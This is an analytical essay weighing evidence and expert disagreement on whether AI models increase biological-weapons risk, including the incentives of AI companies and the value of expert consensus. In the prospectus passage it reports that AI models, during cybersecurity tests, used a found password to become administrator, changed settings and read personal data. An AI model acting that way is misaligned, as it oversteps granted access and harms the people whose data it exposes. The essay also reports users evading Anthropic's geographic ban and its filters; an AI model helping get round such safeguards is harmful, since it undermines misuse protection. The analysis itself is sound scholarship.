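Roger Brent and Greg McKelvey of RAND reached a much more alarming conclusion, but they examined language models, the kind of AI behind chatbots. In *Contemporary Foundation AI Models Increase Biological Weapons Risk* (Brent and McKelvey, 2025), they argued that safety assessments give false comfort because they treat tacit knowledge as a barrier and rely on poor tests. In the June version of the paper, they listed steps in making a weapon that a model can describe in words. They judged that three models from 2024 could accurately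 guide a user through recovering live poliovirus from synthetic DNA. They were assessing the quality of the instructions, which does not show what a novice could do with them.

The claims "AI cannot design a pandemic pathogen" and "AI makes biological weapons easier to build" could both be correct, because they describe different tools and different tasks. Someone who rebuilds a known virus needs instructions and materials but no new design, so a chatbot might help with that even if no biological tool could design a worse virus.

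These experts still disagree about how hard it is to physically produce a pathogen. The National Academies committee judged that biological tools do not necessarily make it easier to turn a design into a living pathogen. Brent and McKelvey think a language model can talk a person through much of that work. If they are right, production is a weaker barrier than the committee thought, although the committee was not assessing chatbots.

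The conclusions also have different kinds of authority. The National Academies committee had to agree on a text, while Brent and McKelvey were two RAND researchers making their own argument. Other RAND researchers had published an exercise in 2024 in which language models gave no significant advantage in planning an attack, so it would be misleading to attribute either conclusion to RAND as a whole.

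### The strongest case for doubt

The fullest sceptical review is *The Reality of AI and Biorisk* by Peppin, Reuel and colleagues (2025), presented at an academic conference that June. They concluded that the language models and biological tools of the time posed no immediate risk, and that popular fears went beyond the evidence.

One review examined four studies of whether language models help people plan a biological attack. In the most alarming one, three small groups of students without scientific training used chatbots to plan an attack, and the researchers concluded that language models would make pandemic agents widely accessible. But no group worked with the internet alone, so the study could not measure how much the chatbots added. RAND's exercise with 45 people and an OpenAI study with 100 compared people who had a language model with people who had only the internet, and neither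 found a statistically significant difference. Anthropic reported "minor uplift" from its Claude 3 model without giving full statistical details.

Peppin and colleagues also argue that planning is only an early part of an attack. An attacker has to form an intention, choose an agent, obtain its genetic sequence, turn the sequence into a live agent, grow and test it, and then release it effectively. They found no empirical study of how help with information affects the later steps. They cite some estimates that about 30,000 people worldwide have the necessary skills and access to materials.

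An invented example shows why the later steps matter. Suppose a novice has a 50% chance of finding a workable plan, a 1% chance of making the pathogen and a 10% chance of releasing it effectively. The chance of doing all three is 0.05%. A chatbot that guaranteed a workable plan would raise this to only 0.1%. If it also coached the novice well enough to raise the chance of making the pathogen from 1% to 20%, the total would be 2%, forty times the original figure. The sceptics' case therefore depends heavily on AI being much better at supplying information than at teaching laboratory work.

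Sonia Ben Ouagrham-Gormley of George Mason University interviewed scientists who had worked in the American and Soviet biological weapons programmes, and found that each stage of the work needed different, highly trained specialists. She told Matsakis (2023), in *Why AI-assisted bioterrorism became a top concern for OpenAI and Anthropic*, that tacit knowledge exists in every field but matters especially in biology "because of the fragility of the raw material". Bacteria and viruses can die or change if, for example, the acidity of the water is wrong. She thought AI might eventually replace some of the specialists' work, but not the practical wisdom that comes from time in a laboratory.

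Brent and McKelvey's main counterexample is a Norwegian ultranationalist who taught himself the complex chemistry needed to make an explosive. The case shows that a determined amateur can sometimes do without a teacher. But it involves chemistry, and Ben Ouagrham-Gormley's point was that living material is harder to handle. They also chose the case because the man succeeded, and people who try and fail are much less likely to become case studies.

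A better reply is that some tacit knowledge can be written down after all. The o3 model's score on the virology troubleshooting test is one sign of this. Harvard's Belfer Center also considers lower barriers the most immediate danger, partly because language models can now stand in for knowledge that once took decades of experience. But most beginners did not get through the laboratory trial, even with access to o3 and similar models. So far, the tacit-knowledge argument has held up better for novices than Brent and McKelvey expected.

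Peppin and colleagues' argument has weaknesses too. The four studies tested models no newer than GPT-4 and Claude 3, and stronger ones had been released by the time the paper came out. The studies were also small, so they could easily have missed a real effect. Peppin and colleagues acknowledge the small samples and limit their conclusions to the models of the time. Their paper is a good argument against claiming that the danger was already established, but it does little to justify ignoring later models.

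### AI as a normal technology

Kapoor, one of Peppin's co-authors, makes a broader case for doubt with Narayanan in their 2025 essay *AI as Normal Technology*. They expect AI to change the world over decades, as electricity did, because people and organisations take a long time to adopt new methods. On this view, an impressive test score is weak evidence of how soon a technology will have large effects.

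Kapoor and Narayanan also doubt that safeguards inside a model do much to prevent misuse. A model that writes a persuasive email has no way of distinguishing a marketer from a fraudster. They prefer defences at points an attack has to pass through, such as filters on incoming email. DNA screening is a defence of this type, so Kapoor's signature on the June letter is consistent with his scepticism.

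The argument about slow adoption is more reassuring for the economy than for security. Criminals don't need the approvals that can delay a new tool in a hospital for years, and a single group of early adopters could be enough to cause a catastrophe. The argument about safeguards is stronger, and some of its best support has since come from Anthropic.

### Doubters employed by AI developers

*The Reality of AI and Biorisk* has thirteen authors, four of whom worked for companies that build language models. Aidan Peppin, Nick Frosst and Sara Hooker were at Cohere, and Marie Pellat was at Mistral AI. The others worked at universities or at the Ada Lovelace Institute, a British research organisation.

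These companies can benefit from doubt about the risks, just as Anthropic might benefit from alarm. Peppin and colleagues recommend concentrating on models built for biology "rather than all general purpose AI models", and they advise against compulsory tests that lack scientific rigour. Following that advice would reduce the burden on companies that sell general-purpose models. Tests and safeguards also take a larger share of a smaller developer's income. A company that lets people download some of its models, as Mistral does, has particular reason to resist rules that only work if it can monitor every user.

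The authors' affiliations do not make the paper wrong. Most of its authors did not work for a developer, and anyone can check whether the four studies included a comparison group. Cohere and Mistral compete with Anthropic and OpenAI, and people at all four companies have taken positions that suit their employers. The disagreement is therefore not simply between companies that exaggerate the danger and independent scientists who correct them.

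### Viruses designed with AI

The National Academies' statement that no tool could design a virus from scratch began to look outdated within months. In February 2026, Bengio and colleagues reported that researchers had used a large biological model to generate a significantly altered virus, the first use of generative AI to design a whole genome. The virus infects bacteria, not people. That same month, *AI-Enabled Biological Design and the Risks of Synthetic Biology* (2026), a commentary from the University of Virginia, still presented the National Academies' statement as a description of current AI capabilities.

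In September, Guerra (2026) argued in *Newly created viruses are a warning* that scientists had shown AI could help produce novel viruses, and that governments should build several layers of defence before anyone used this ability to cause harm.

How far this contradicts the committee depends on what counts as a new virus. In *How to Defend Against AI-Designed Viruses*, Kaelber (2026) accepts that laboratories have grown viruses designed by AI but maintains that AI cannot invent one "from whole cloth". He studies how viruses move between species and uses AI in bioengineering. He thinks AI tools already beat experts at some design tasks, which lets moderately skilled people design dangerous changes to existing viruses, but that these people would still need access to specialised supplies to make the altered virus.

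The most important change he describes is that designs now work far more often. For proteins that have to attach to a particular target, about one design in a thousand worked in 2022, compared with about half in 2025. A team that needs five working proteins would once have had to test around 5,000 designs, and now might test ten. This weakens the old argument that testing would take too much work, but only for designing single proteins, which is relatively simple. Predicting how a whole virus will spread among people is much harder.

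In one of its "if-then" examples, the committee had already said that officials should assess the risk of weapons development if AI models could "predictably generate a novel replication-competent virus", meaning one that can copy itself. Researchers have arguably met part of that condition, although a few successes do not make the process predictable.

Outsiders can check this evidence more easily than most, because a designed virus either copies itself or doesn't, and another laboratory can repeat the experiment with a harmless one. Showing that the result brings anyone closer to building a weapon is much harder. The Congressional Research Service's *Artificial Intelligence and Biosecurity Issues* points out that people still have to synthesise an AI-generated design and test whether it does what the model predicted.

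### The cases Anthropic disclosed in September 2026

Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) describes five cases in which scientists used Claude for research that could support biological weapons. All the scientists had hidden their location to get around Anthropic's ban on users in certain countries.

| Research | What Claude contributed | What the safeguards did |
|---|---|---|
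| Making a mosquito-borne virus spread more easily and evade immunity | Later, editing of research documents | Blocked the original grant application |
| Adapting bird flu to mammals | Mostly clerical help with planning and data | Confined the user to weaker models |
| How relatives of smallpox evade the immune system | A complete grant application in about an hour | Did not block it |
| Animal venoms | Help with a catalogue of toxins and a design program | Largely let the work proceed |
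| Redesigning toxins for a national programme | Help with designs and progress reports | Largely let the work proceed |

News coverage made this sound more like a foiled attack than Anthropic had. The New York Times' *Anthropic says it blocked possible efforts to build biological weapons* referred to "potential plots", while Anthropic wrote that the users were working scientists, that it did not claim they meant harm, and that the cases were not evidence of an imminent threat. The headline's word "blocked" is also only partly right, because Claude gave at least some help in every case. Anthropic eventually banned the accounts it found, but the operator of the platform in the virus case was back within days.

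Much of the research had an obvious peaceful use. Studying how bird flu adapts to mammals can help scientists recognise a dangerous natural strain, and the venom project aimed to find new painkillers. Anthropic also searched 30 days of activity linked to hostile states' institutions and found about 35 research efforts, most of them ordinary civilian science.

The cases provide little evidence about novices. These users had training and colleagues, and several had access to laboratories, so they already had the tacit knowledge that sceptics think a chatbot cannot supply. If AI helps such people, it does so by saving them time. That bears on whether AI mainly makes existing experts more efficient or enables beginners, a question Bengio and colleagues left open. Even if Anthropic's account is accurate in every detail, it is compatible with Ben Ouagrham-Gormley's view.

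Outsiders can check very little of Anthropic's account. The company withheld the names of the institutions, the countries and some of the biological details, partly to protect the scientists. It shared findings with government authorities and other AI companies, but the public has only its description. One X user complained that Anthropic "says more stuff that cannot be verified", according to The National (2026). The complaint is fair, though Anthropic had good reasons for secrecy.

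The cyber cases in the same publication are easier to check. Anthropic described a Russian-speaking group that took over hotel Wi-Fi systems to spy on guests connected with Ukraine, and Microsoft had published its own account of the method in July. Anthropic also released technical traces of some operations, such as internet addresses, which other security teams can look for in their own records, but no similar evidence exists for a conversation about a grant application.

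Anthropic had something to gain from publishing the biological cases. It used them to argue that companies should offer the strongest biological abilities only to vetted users and should keep enough data to spot misuse, which would also help it shut out unauthorised resellers. But the disclosure was embarrassing, because Anthropic had to admit that its filters had let three of the five projects through. It concluded that a filter cannot reliably identify a user's intent in technical research. Kapoor and Narayanan had argued something similar about safeguards in general, but they put more trust in defences outside the model, while Anthropic wants to know more about its users.

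### When chatbots operate the biological tools

The National Academies and RAND papers each considered one kind of AI. *Frontier AI Agents and Biological Tools*, published in July 2026 by the Frontier Model Forum, the AI developers' association, considers what agents and biological tools could do together. Agents are language models that can carry out a series of tasks and use other software. Many biological tools require programming skills and specialist knowledge. An agent could choose the right tool, prepare the data and explain the results, so a person might no longer need all of that expertise.

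The Frontier Model Forum warns that agents may lower the barriers for non-experts and may also help experts develop worse threats than they can now. This would undermine a reassuring reading of the 2025 reviews, that chatbots can't design anything and design tools are too difficult for beginners.

The brief explains how this might happen but offers little evidence that it has. It draws on unnamed experts at the member companies and elsewhere, gives no estimate of the risk, and mostly describes what agents "may" or "could" do. To support its claim that agents might reduce the practical burden of an attack, it cites RAND's 2024 exercise, which found no significant advantage from AI. Outsiders can check some of the newer references, including a RAND assessment from June 2026 in which agents managed the initial steps of choosing and running several biological tools. That result supports the concern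 about access, but running a program is still far from making a pathogen.

An outside workshop found less cause for worry in one case. In *Violet Teaming in Practice*, Batalis, Connors and colleagues (2026) asked small groups of virologists, security specialists and policy experts to imagine an AI system that would help the Department of Defense detect new pathogens, and then to play well-funded attackers who wanted to misuse it. The groups judged that the system was not particularly useful for designing a harmful agent and would make an attack slower and more complicated. They thought it more realistic that attackers would feed the system false data to set off alarms and distract from a real attack.

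The exercise used an imaginary detection system, so the result doesn't apply to design tools. But it is a reason not to treat every combination of AI and biology as equally dangerous. When the groups considered a specific system, they identified a different danger from the one people usually stress in public debate.

### Whether the sceptics have changed position

None of the prominent sceptics appears to have publicly reversed their view. In October 2026, Kaelber still counted Claus Wilke and David Bellamy, who each have experience of both AI and synthetic virus design, among the biologists who dismiss the danger. Kaelber thinks dismissing it encourages complacency, but he is almost as critical of people who expect AI to invent a civilisation-ending virus.

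Some apparent changes of view are not real. Kapoor's support for DNA screening fits views he already held. He and two of his co-authors on the sceptical paper, Stephen Casper and Rishi Bommasani, also helped write the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, which expresses more concern than that paper, but its disclaimer means that their names can't be taken as agreement with it. Casper also co-wrote a 2025 study on removing dangerous material from AI training data. A person can work on that as a precaution while thinking that current models are not yet a serious threat.

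Rocco Casagrande is a clearer example of an expert who changed his estimate. His firm, Gryphon Scientific, spent more than 150 hours testing Claude for Anthropic in 2023, and he told Matsakis that the models were "a lot more capable than I thought they would be". Anthropic paid for the work, which is a reason for caution. But Gryphon also took part in the RAND and OpenAI studies that found no significant uplift, so its work has not always produced alarming results.

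The sceptics have had reasonable grounds to keep their view. Peppin and colleagues asked for tests that cover the physical work as well as access to information, and the largest such test so far found little benefit for beginners. The AI-designed viruses are a stronger challenge to the sceptics' view, because Peppin and colleagues' paper also covered biological AI tools. The sceptics could still reply that skilled scientists made those viruses in well-equipped laboratories.

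## What agreement among experts can show

Agreement among experts is evidence for a claim only if they would have been less likely to agree had the claim been false. That depends on how often they are right, whether they formed their opinions independently and what they stand to gain. Mathematicians and philosophers have studied all three factors, and their results suggest that agreement among a large panel is often much weaker evidence than the panel's size implies.

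### Condorcet's jury theorem

In 1785 the French mathematician Condorcet proved a theorem about groups that vote on a question with one correct and one incorrect answer. Dietrich and Spiekermann set out its two premises in *Jury Theorems*. The first is that every voter has the same chance of being right, and that this chance is above one half. The second is that the voters' chances are independent, so one voter's mistake doesn't make another's more likely. If both premises hold, the chance that the majority is correct rises toward certainty as the group grows.

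As an illustration, suppose five experts consider whether AI already helps attackers, and each has a 70% chance of being right. The majority is right if three, four or five of them are:

10 × 0.7³ × 0.3² + 5 × 0.7⁴ × 0.3 + 0.7⁵ ≈ 0.31 + 0.36 + 0.17 = 84%

If 25 experts independently answer a yes-or-no question and each has a 70% chance of being right, the majority will be right 98% of the time. If each has only a 40% chance, a majority of five will be right 32% of the time, and adding more experts will lower that percentage.

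Now suppose all five experts read the same company report and accept its conclusion. They are then all right or all wrong. If such reports are right 70% of the time, the majority is also right 70% of the time, no more often than a single expert.

Partial copying does less damage if it stays below a certain level. Dietrich and Spiekermann describe a version of the theorem in which each voter has some chance of following an opinion leader. If everyone's own judgement is right 70% of the time, a huge group is almost certain to be right as long as each member has less than about a 29% chance of following the leader. Above that level, the group is wrong whenever the leader is, so it is no more reliable than one person.

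Experts can also be wrong together without copying anyone. Dietrich and List (2004) proved in *A model of jury decisions where all jurors have the same evidence* that as a jury with shared evidence grows, the chance that its majority is correct approaches the chance that the evidence isn't misleading. If there were a one-in-five chance that the published studies of AI and biology pointed the wrong way, the majority of even a huge panel of careful readers would be right only about 80% of the time. Dietrich and Spiekermann therefore accept that larger groups tend to do better, but reject the claim that huge groups are infallible.

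### How many opinions a panel is worth

Experts who estimate a probability face the same problem. Clemen and Winkler (1985), in *Limits for the Precision and Value of Information from Dependent Sources*, showed that a set of dependent sources is worth only as much as some smaller number of independent ones. In the simplest case, *n* experts make errors of the same typical size, and the errors of any two experts have a correlation of *r*. The panel is then worth

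*n* / (1 + (*n* − 1)*r*)

independent experts. The Delphi study had 272 panellists. Nobody has measured how strongly their errors were correlated, but suppose *r* was 0.1, which is a weak correlation. The panel would carry the weight of 272 / 28.1, or about 10 independent experts. The 84 who rated weapons and cyberattacks would be worth about nine. No panel could be worth more than ten at that correlation, even with a million members.

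Those 84 answers had a standard deviation of nearly 30 percentage points. If, as before, a tenth of the variance in the experts' errors came from shared causes, those causes would typically make the panel's average about 10 points too high or too low. The study's published interval around the mean does not account for that error. Recruiting more experts from the same circles would narrow the interval without reducing the shared error.

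### When a second opinion counts

Someone who isn't a virologist can't calculate *r*, but can ask how each expert arrived at an opinion. In *Experts*, Goldman (2001) lists five things a layperson can use to choose between experts who disagree: their arguments, how many other experts side with each, their credentials, their interests and their past record. He thinks the record may be the most useful, because laypeople can often check a prediction once its date has passed, even if they couldn't have made it themselves.

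Goldman is wary of judging a claim by how many people agree with it. If a guru's thousand followers believe whatever the guru says, their agreement is no evidence that the guru is right. A second expert's agreement is evidence only if that expert is more likely to agree when the first is right than when the first is wrong. A commentator who repeats 80% of a company's true claims and 80% of its false ones also fails this test, so the repetition is no evidence for the claims.

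A second expert's agreement counts if that expert uses separate evidence, as when two laboratories run their own experiments, or examines the first expert's reasons and is ready to reject them if they are bad. The cryptographers who confirmed the attack on HAWK started from Anthropic's work, but their agreement still counted because they would have noticed if the attack had failed.

*When experts disagree* (2006), a reply to Goldman, argues that his principle isn't true in general and that his formal proof depends on an illegitimate assumption. The principle could fail, for example, when people choose whom to follow. If good judges attract more followers, the size of a following is some evidence of the leader's judgment, even when the followers never check anything.

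Barnett, another philosopher, proposes asking instead whether the agreement was predictable. If an observer could have been certain in advance that twenty people would agree, their shared opinion is no stronger evidence than the opinion of one of them. Companies selling security products could be expected to sign a letter urging everyone to improve their security, but it was harder to predict that Luca Righetti would help report a trial that undercut his own epidemic forecast. By Barnett's test, Righetti's name on that trial should persuade readers more than another security vendor's signature on the letter.

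### When a consensus reflects knowledge

Miller objects in *When is consensus knowledge based?* that Goldman pays too little attention to what groups do well. Experts who divide up a problem have to rely on each other's results, and a committee that argues over a draft often reaches a better conclusion than its members would have reached alone. Readers have good reason to trust views formed in these ways, even though the views are no longer independent.

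Miller asks what best explains a consensus. People can agree because they know something, but also because they share a bias, want to present a united front or benefit from the same conclusion. He thinks knowledge is the best explanation when three conditions hold, each a matter of degree.

First, the experts must mean the same thing and accept the same standards of evidence. Miller's example of failure is the document from a 1994 United Nations conference on population. Governments could all accept it partly because terms such as "women's empowerment" had no fixed meaning. Similarly, the Delphi panellists did not all understand "catastrophe" in the same way.

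Second, several kinds of evidence must seem to support the conclusion. Government tests, companies' reports and software maintainers' records all support the claim that AI models are good at finding software flaws. Support is much weaker for the claim that chatbots can turn novices into virologists, because written tests and the laboratory trial suggest different conclusions.

Third, the people who agree must be diverse, including in who pays them. Miller imagines a consensus, supported by both population studies and chemical analysis, that passive smoking does not raise the risk of lung cancer. Then it turns out that tobacco companies funded all of the research. The evidence looks as varied as before, but the companies' influence now explains the consensus better than knowledge does.

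Even a diverse group can agree on a mistake, because people with different motives sometimes favour the same conclusion. From the mid-1950s, doctors agreed for about thirty years that excess stomach acid caused ulcers. A prominent scientist had apparently refuted the rival theory that bacteria caused them, and most physiologists thought the stomach was too acidic for bacteria to survive. Drug companies also earned more from antacids that patients took for years than they would have from one course of antibiotics. In 1984 Barry Marshall infected himself with the bacteria and then cured himself to support the bacterial theory, and he later shared a Nobel Prize for the work.

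Experts may also hide their disagreements. In 1956 leading American geneticists hid major disputes about safe doses when they published a joint report on atomic radiation. They worried that physicists would otherwise take over the subject, and they thought the public coped badly with uncertainty. This is a reason to be careful with summaries of meetings whose organisers publish no vote count, such as the 2025 biosecurity roundtable.

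### What a warning is worth when the speaker has a stake

Bayes' rule shows how much a financial stake should reduce the weight of someone's testimony. It updates the odds that a claim is true:

odds after the warning = odds before × (chance of a warning if the risk is real ÷ chance of a warning if it isn't)

Suppose a reader starts out thinking there is a 20% chance that some risk is real. Suppose also that an expert with nothing to gain would warn about the risk 90% of the time if it were real and 30% of the time if it weren't. In 100 such cases, the expert would give 18 correct warnings (90% of 20) and 24 false alarms (30% of 80), so a reader who hears a warning should raise the estimate to 18 out of 42, or 43%. The table compares this expert with two companies. All the numbers are invented for illustration.

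| Speaker | Warns if risk is real | Warns if it isn't | Belief after a warning | Belief after silence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No stake | 90% | 30% | 43% | 3% |
| Gains from alarm | 80% | 60% | 25% | 11% |
| Loses from alarm | 30% | 5% | 60% | 16% |

The company that gains from alarm is only a third more likely to give a warning if the risk is real than if it isn't, so its warning raises belief in the risk from 20% to just 25%. The warning would be evidence against the risk only if the company were more likely to give one when the risk wasn't real, and a motive to exaggerate doesn't imply that. The company that loses from alarm rarely gives a warning, so its warnings are stronger evidence than the neutral expert's, while its silence is very weak evidence.

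The website If Anyone Builds It accompanies a book that argues against building superintelligent AI. Its page *Isn’t this all just fear-mongering by AI leaders* argues that executives' motives have no bearing on how a very capable machine would behave, so people should examine the technology itself. That is true, and the advice is good for readers who can follow it. But most people have to rely on testimony, so motives do matter to them. The hard part is deciding which row of the table an AI company belongs in.

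### The case that companies exaggerate

A company could exaggerate a danger to make its products look powerful, attract investors or influence regulation. David Sacks, then President Trump's adviser on AI, made the best-known accusation of this kind in October 2025, when he wrote that Anthropic was "running a sophisticated regulatory capture strategy based on fear-mongering" (Pietsch, 2025, *Anthropic Is Running a Strategy Based on Fear-Mongering*). He was still making the charge in August 2026 (Fortune, 2026).

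A safety law can give large AI companies an advantage over smaller ones. Suppose a law costs every AI developer $10 million a year. A developer with $10 billion in revenue would spend 0.1% of its revenue on compliance, while one with $50 million would spend 20%. The larger company could sincerely support the law and still benefit from the burden on its rivals.

Nicolas Kayser-Bril (2026), of the research and advocacy group AlgorithmWatch, offers a historical version of the argument in *How "existential risk" became the AI industry's most successful strategy*. He writes that when evidence turned against a company's product in the twentieth century, the company usually tried to create doubt. He thinks the large AI companies defend themselves differently, by talking constantly about possible future risks.

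Events in June 2026 made the suspicion easier to believe. Stan (2026), in *OpenAI and Anthropic warn of AI risks while racing to IPO*, points out that within two weeks both companies released new models, filed preliminary paperwork to sell shares and called for some way to slow AI development worldwide. Anthropic's proposed pause depended on no competitor using it to get ahead, a condition that few people expected anyone to meet soon, according to The Star's *OpenAI, Anthropic warn of AI dangers* (2026). A proposal with that condition commits a company to very little. Gary Marcus, an academic critic of AI hype, told reporters that the talk of slowing down struck him as "pre-IPO marketing" to address a public backlash. He was accusing the companies of trying to look responsible, which is different from the older charge of "doom marketing", in which a company advertises its products as "so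 good that they're bad", in the words of Bloomberg's *Global Capitalism Bets It All on AI Future Alarming Voters* (2026).

The argument resumed in September, when Evan Hubinger of Anthropic warned publicly that there was still no plan for keeping superintelligent AI under human control. Many people took his post for a blunder or deliberate fear marketing, according to Axios' *AI's extinction debate breaks containment* (2026). In a letter quoted in City AM's *Anthropic touts ‘strongest safeguards’ as AI warning dogs IPO push*, the British politician Darren Jones noted that views ranged from "the end of humanity" to "marketing hype" and argued that governments had to act either way.

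Most of these warnings were about AI escaping human control, so they are only indirect evidence on the companies' claims about hacking and pathogens.

### Replies to the charge of hype

The oldest reply is that researchers were describing the dangers of advanced AI years before these companies existed. Axios points out that Geoffrey Hinton, who won a Nobel Prize for his work on neural networks, has been giving similar warnings for years. This history makes it unlikely that anyone invented the concern to sell shares, but it does not show that companies now give the concern the right amount of emphasis.

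A second reply is that frightening people is bad for business. The technology analyst David Linthicum told Fortune (2026) that a company that spends trillions on something powerful enough to scare people should expect the government to intervene. The US government suspended foreign nationals' access to two of Anthropic's best models in the same month that the company filed its papers. A marketing department is unlikely to have planned that, although it might have misjudged the risk of government intervention.

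Jack Clark, an Anthropic co-founder, called Sacks's attack "perplexing" and said the company agreed with the administration in many areas, according to The Decoder's *Trump's AI advisor accuses Anthropic of "regulatory capture"*. This reply does little to rebut the charge of regulatory capture, because a company can agree with a government on most things and still want rules that suit it.

The accusers have interests too. Sacks is a technology investor, and investors in small AI companies lose money if regulation favours large ones. Yann LeCun, who has made similar arguments, was for years the chief AI scientist at Meta, which gave away models that strict rules could have made harder to release. By the logic of the table, their accusations should also be given less weight.

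The timing is weaker evidence than it looks. OpenAI and Anthropic were each releasing a model every four to six weeks, so any warning from either company would have come within three weeks of one of its releases. Filings to sell shares are much rarer, so a warning that coincides with one is more suspicious. But a company tends to file when its technology is improving quickly, which is also when its researchers have most reason to worry. A fairer test would compare how often each company gives warnings in the year before and the year after it sells shares.

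### The case that companies play the risk down

The history of tobacco suggests that companies would normally understate the dangers of their products rather than exaggerate them. In December 1953, Kayser-Bril writes, American cigarette executives met in New York to discuss the research on smoking and decided to respond by calling for more research. An AI company could also benefit from doubt about the dangers. If it admits that a model could help someone attack a hospital and then releases that model, a victim's lawyer can use the admission in court, and legislators have a reason to restrict the product.

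Employment can keep people quiet even if nobody orders them to be. Hinton left Google in May 2023 so that he could speak freely about risk (Fortune, 2026). *Inside Anthropic's culture clash* (Nolan, 2026) reports that Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic in September 2026 and accused it of recklessness for continuing to develop advanced AI. Steven Adler, a former OpenAI safety researcher, told Nolan that many researchers he knows consider Anthropic the company most likely "to get everyone killed". Critics like these think Anthropic's warnings are too mild and its conduct doesn't match them. Anthropic replied that it wants to prove a developer can be careful and still succeed commercially, so that others will compete on safety.

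People who resign are not representative of all employees, since the most worried are the most likely to leave. Still, their testimony has an unusual combination of strengths, because they have seen the inside of a company and may have given up a lot of money to leave it.

A company can also have both biases at once, since it gains most by saying that AI in general will soon be extremely powerful and that its own current products are safe. Meredith Whittaker, the president of the messaging app Signal, makes a version of this argument when she says that talk of distant threats hides present harms such as surveillance and job losses. If she is right, readers should discount a company's general warnings about the future and its reassurances about its current products, and give more weight to specific admissions about those products, which neither bias explains well.

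Anthropic's prospectus, the document it had to publish before selling shares, contains both general warnings and specific admissions. *Anthropic's IPO outlines AI's extraordinary risks* (Mills, 2026) reports that its list of risks fills more than 90 pages and includes "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity". Every company that goes public has to describe its risks, and leaving one out can lead to lawsuits, so lawyers tend to include every risk they can imagine. Anthropic used 69,800 words to describe its risks, and the quantum-computing company Quantinuum used about 50,000. *Anthropic's IPO filing spends 69,800 words on AI's risks to investors* (Chakravorti, 2026) criticizes Anthropic's list for covering mostly what investors could lose, with little on the risks to everyone else.

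A warning that lawyers would have included anyway is weak evidence of risk. But Anthropic also disclosed that four of its models had broken into other organisations' real systems during cybersecurity tests. In one case, a model used a password it had found to become an administrator, changed the system's settings and read someone's personal information. Anthropic had little reason to disclose this unless it had happened, so the disclosure is much better evidence of cyber risk than the warning about humanity.

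### What medicine has found about funding

Medicine has a longer record of checking whether funding affects conclusions. Friedberg and colleagues (1999), whose study Goldman cites, compared published reports on new cancer drugs. They found that 38% of the reports sponsored by non-profit organisations reached unfavourable conclusions, compared with 5% of those sponsored by drug companies. Readers therefore learned very little from a favourable or neutral conclusion in a company-sponsored report, because 95% of those reports reached one.

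The gap could have arisen without anyone falsifying results. Companies may have paid for studies of drugs that already looked promising, chosen weak comparisons or left disappointing results unpublished. Goldman also worries about biases that affect a whole field, which are harder for outsiders to detect. Researchers who compete for money and recognition may get into the habit of overstating their evidence. That could happen in biosecurity or AI safety even without company involvement, because grants in those fields depend on donors believing the danger is serious.

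Funding can distort AI research in the same ways it can distort research in other fields. A company can choose tasks and participants that suit it, or decide not to publish. The same protections also apply, such as registering the main measure in advance.

Drug research is a much weaker guide to the direction of the bias. A drug company nearly always wants its drug to look good, but an AI company might want its model to look either powerful or harmless. The few company studies of biological uplift don't show which motive is stronger. OpenAI's found no significant effect, while Anthropic's test of Claude Opus 4 found a substantial one. Analysts would need roughly 25 studies with company funding and 25 without to detect a gap as wide as the one in cancer research. They would also have to compare studies of similar models, since a company's results could look more alarming simply because it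 tested a newer model.

### Shared tests, staff and donors

Outside researchers can be free of financial stakes and still depend on the companies for their facts. In September 2026 the epidemiologist Katelyn Jetelina wondered in her newsletter whether the companies' warnings were a ploy to raise their value before a share sale. Her article, which Portside republished as *What AI Can and Cannot Do in Biosecurity* (2026), then cited Anthropic's own five case studies as evidence that people were already trying to use AI for harm. She described even the search for painkillers as an effort to make toxins more dangerous, although Anthropic had not claimed that the users meant harm.

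A reader who saw both accounts might think an independent scientist had confirmed Anthropic's, even though there was only one source. Jetelina also explained that viruses rarely combine high lethality with easy spread, and that someone still has to do the physical work in a laboratory. Her opinion on those points is separate evidence, and it makes the danger look smaller.

In the table's invented example, a warning from the company that gains from alarm raises belief from 20% to 25%. Belief then rises to 50% if an outside expert reaches the same conclusion from her own tests, but should stay at 25% if she only repeats what the company found. The UK's AI Security Institute is closer to the first case because it designs and runs its own tests.

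Staff also carry ideas from one organisation to another. Seven former OpenAI employees founded Anthropic in 2021, and Nolan reports that most of its early staff came from the AI safety community. Many also belonged to the effective altruism movement. People also move from AI companies to outside groups. Adler left OpenAI and co-founded Guidelight AI Standards, which sets safety benchmarks for AI companies. When an Anthropic employee and a researcher at a non-profit agree about biological weapons, they may have learned the same arguments from the same people years earlier. However, the bitter split between Anthropic and many of its former allies shows that people with a shared background can still disagree, at least about what a responsible company should do.

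Donors overlap as well. The table lists some of those behind the work on which the debate relies.

| Donor | What it has supported |
|---|---|
| Sentinel Bio | The laboratory trial with novices; the campaign for compulsory DNA screening |
| Future of Life Institute | The 2025 biosecurity roundtable in the United States; the 2026 survey of national-security practitioners |
| Coefficient Giving, formerly Open Philanthropy | AI Impacts, which surveys AI researchers; Transformer, which reports on AI companies and their critics |
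| Frontier Model Forum | The laboratory trial with novices |

Of these four, only the Frontier Model Forum belongs to AI developers, but donors can also have ties to developers. Dustin Moskovitz, for example, was an early investor in Anthropic.

Worried donors funded the laboratory trial, and its result was not alarming. Donors probably have more influence over which questions researchers study than over what they find. Someone who thinks AI makes almost no difference to biological weapons will struggle to get funding for a large study of that possibility, because most people willing to pay for one think the danger is real. Readers will therefore find more research by worried people than by unworried ones, even if every study is honest.
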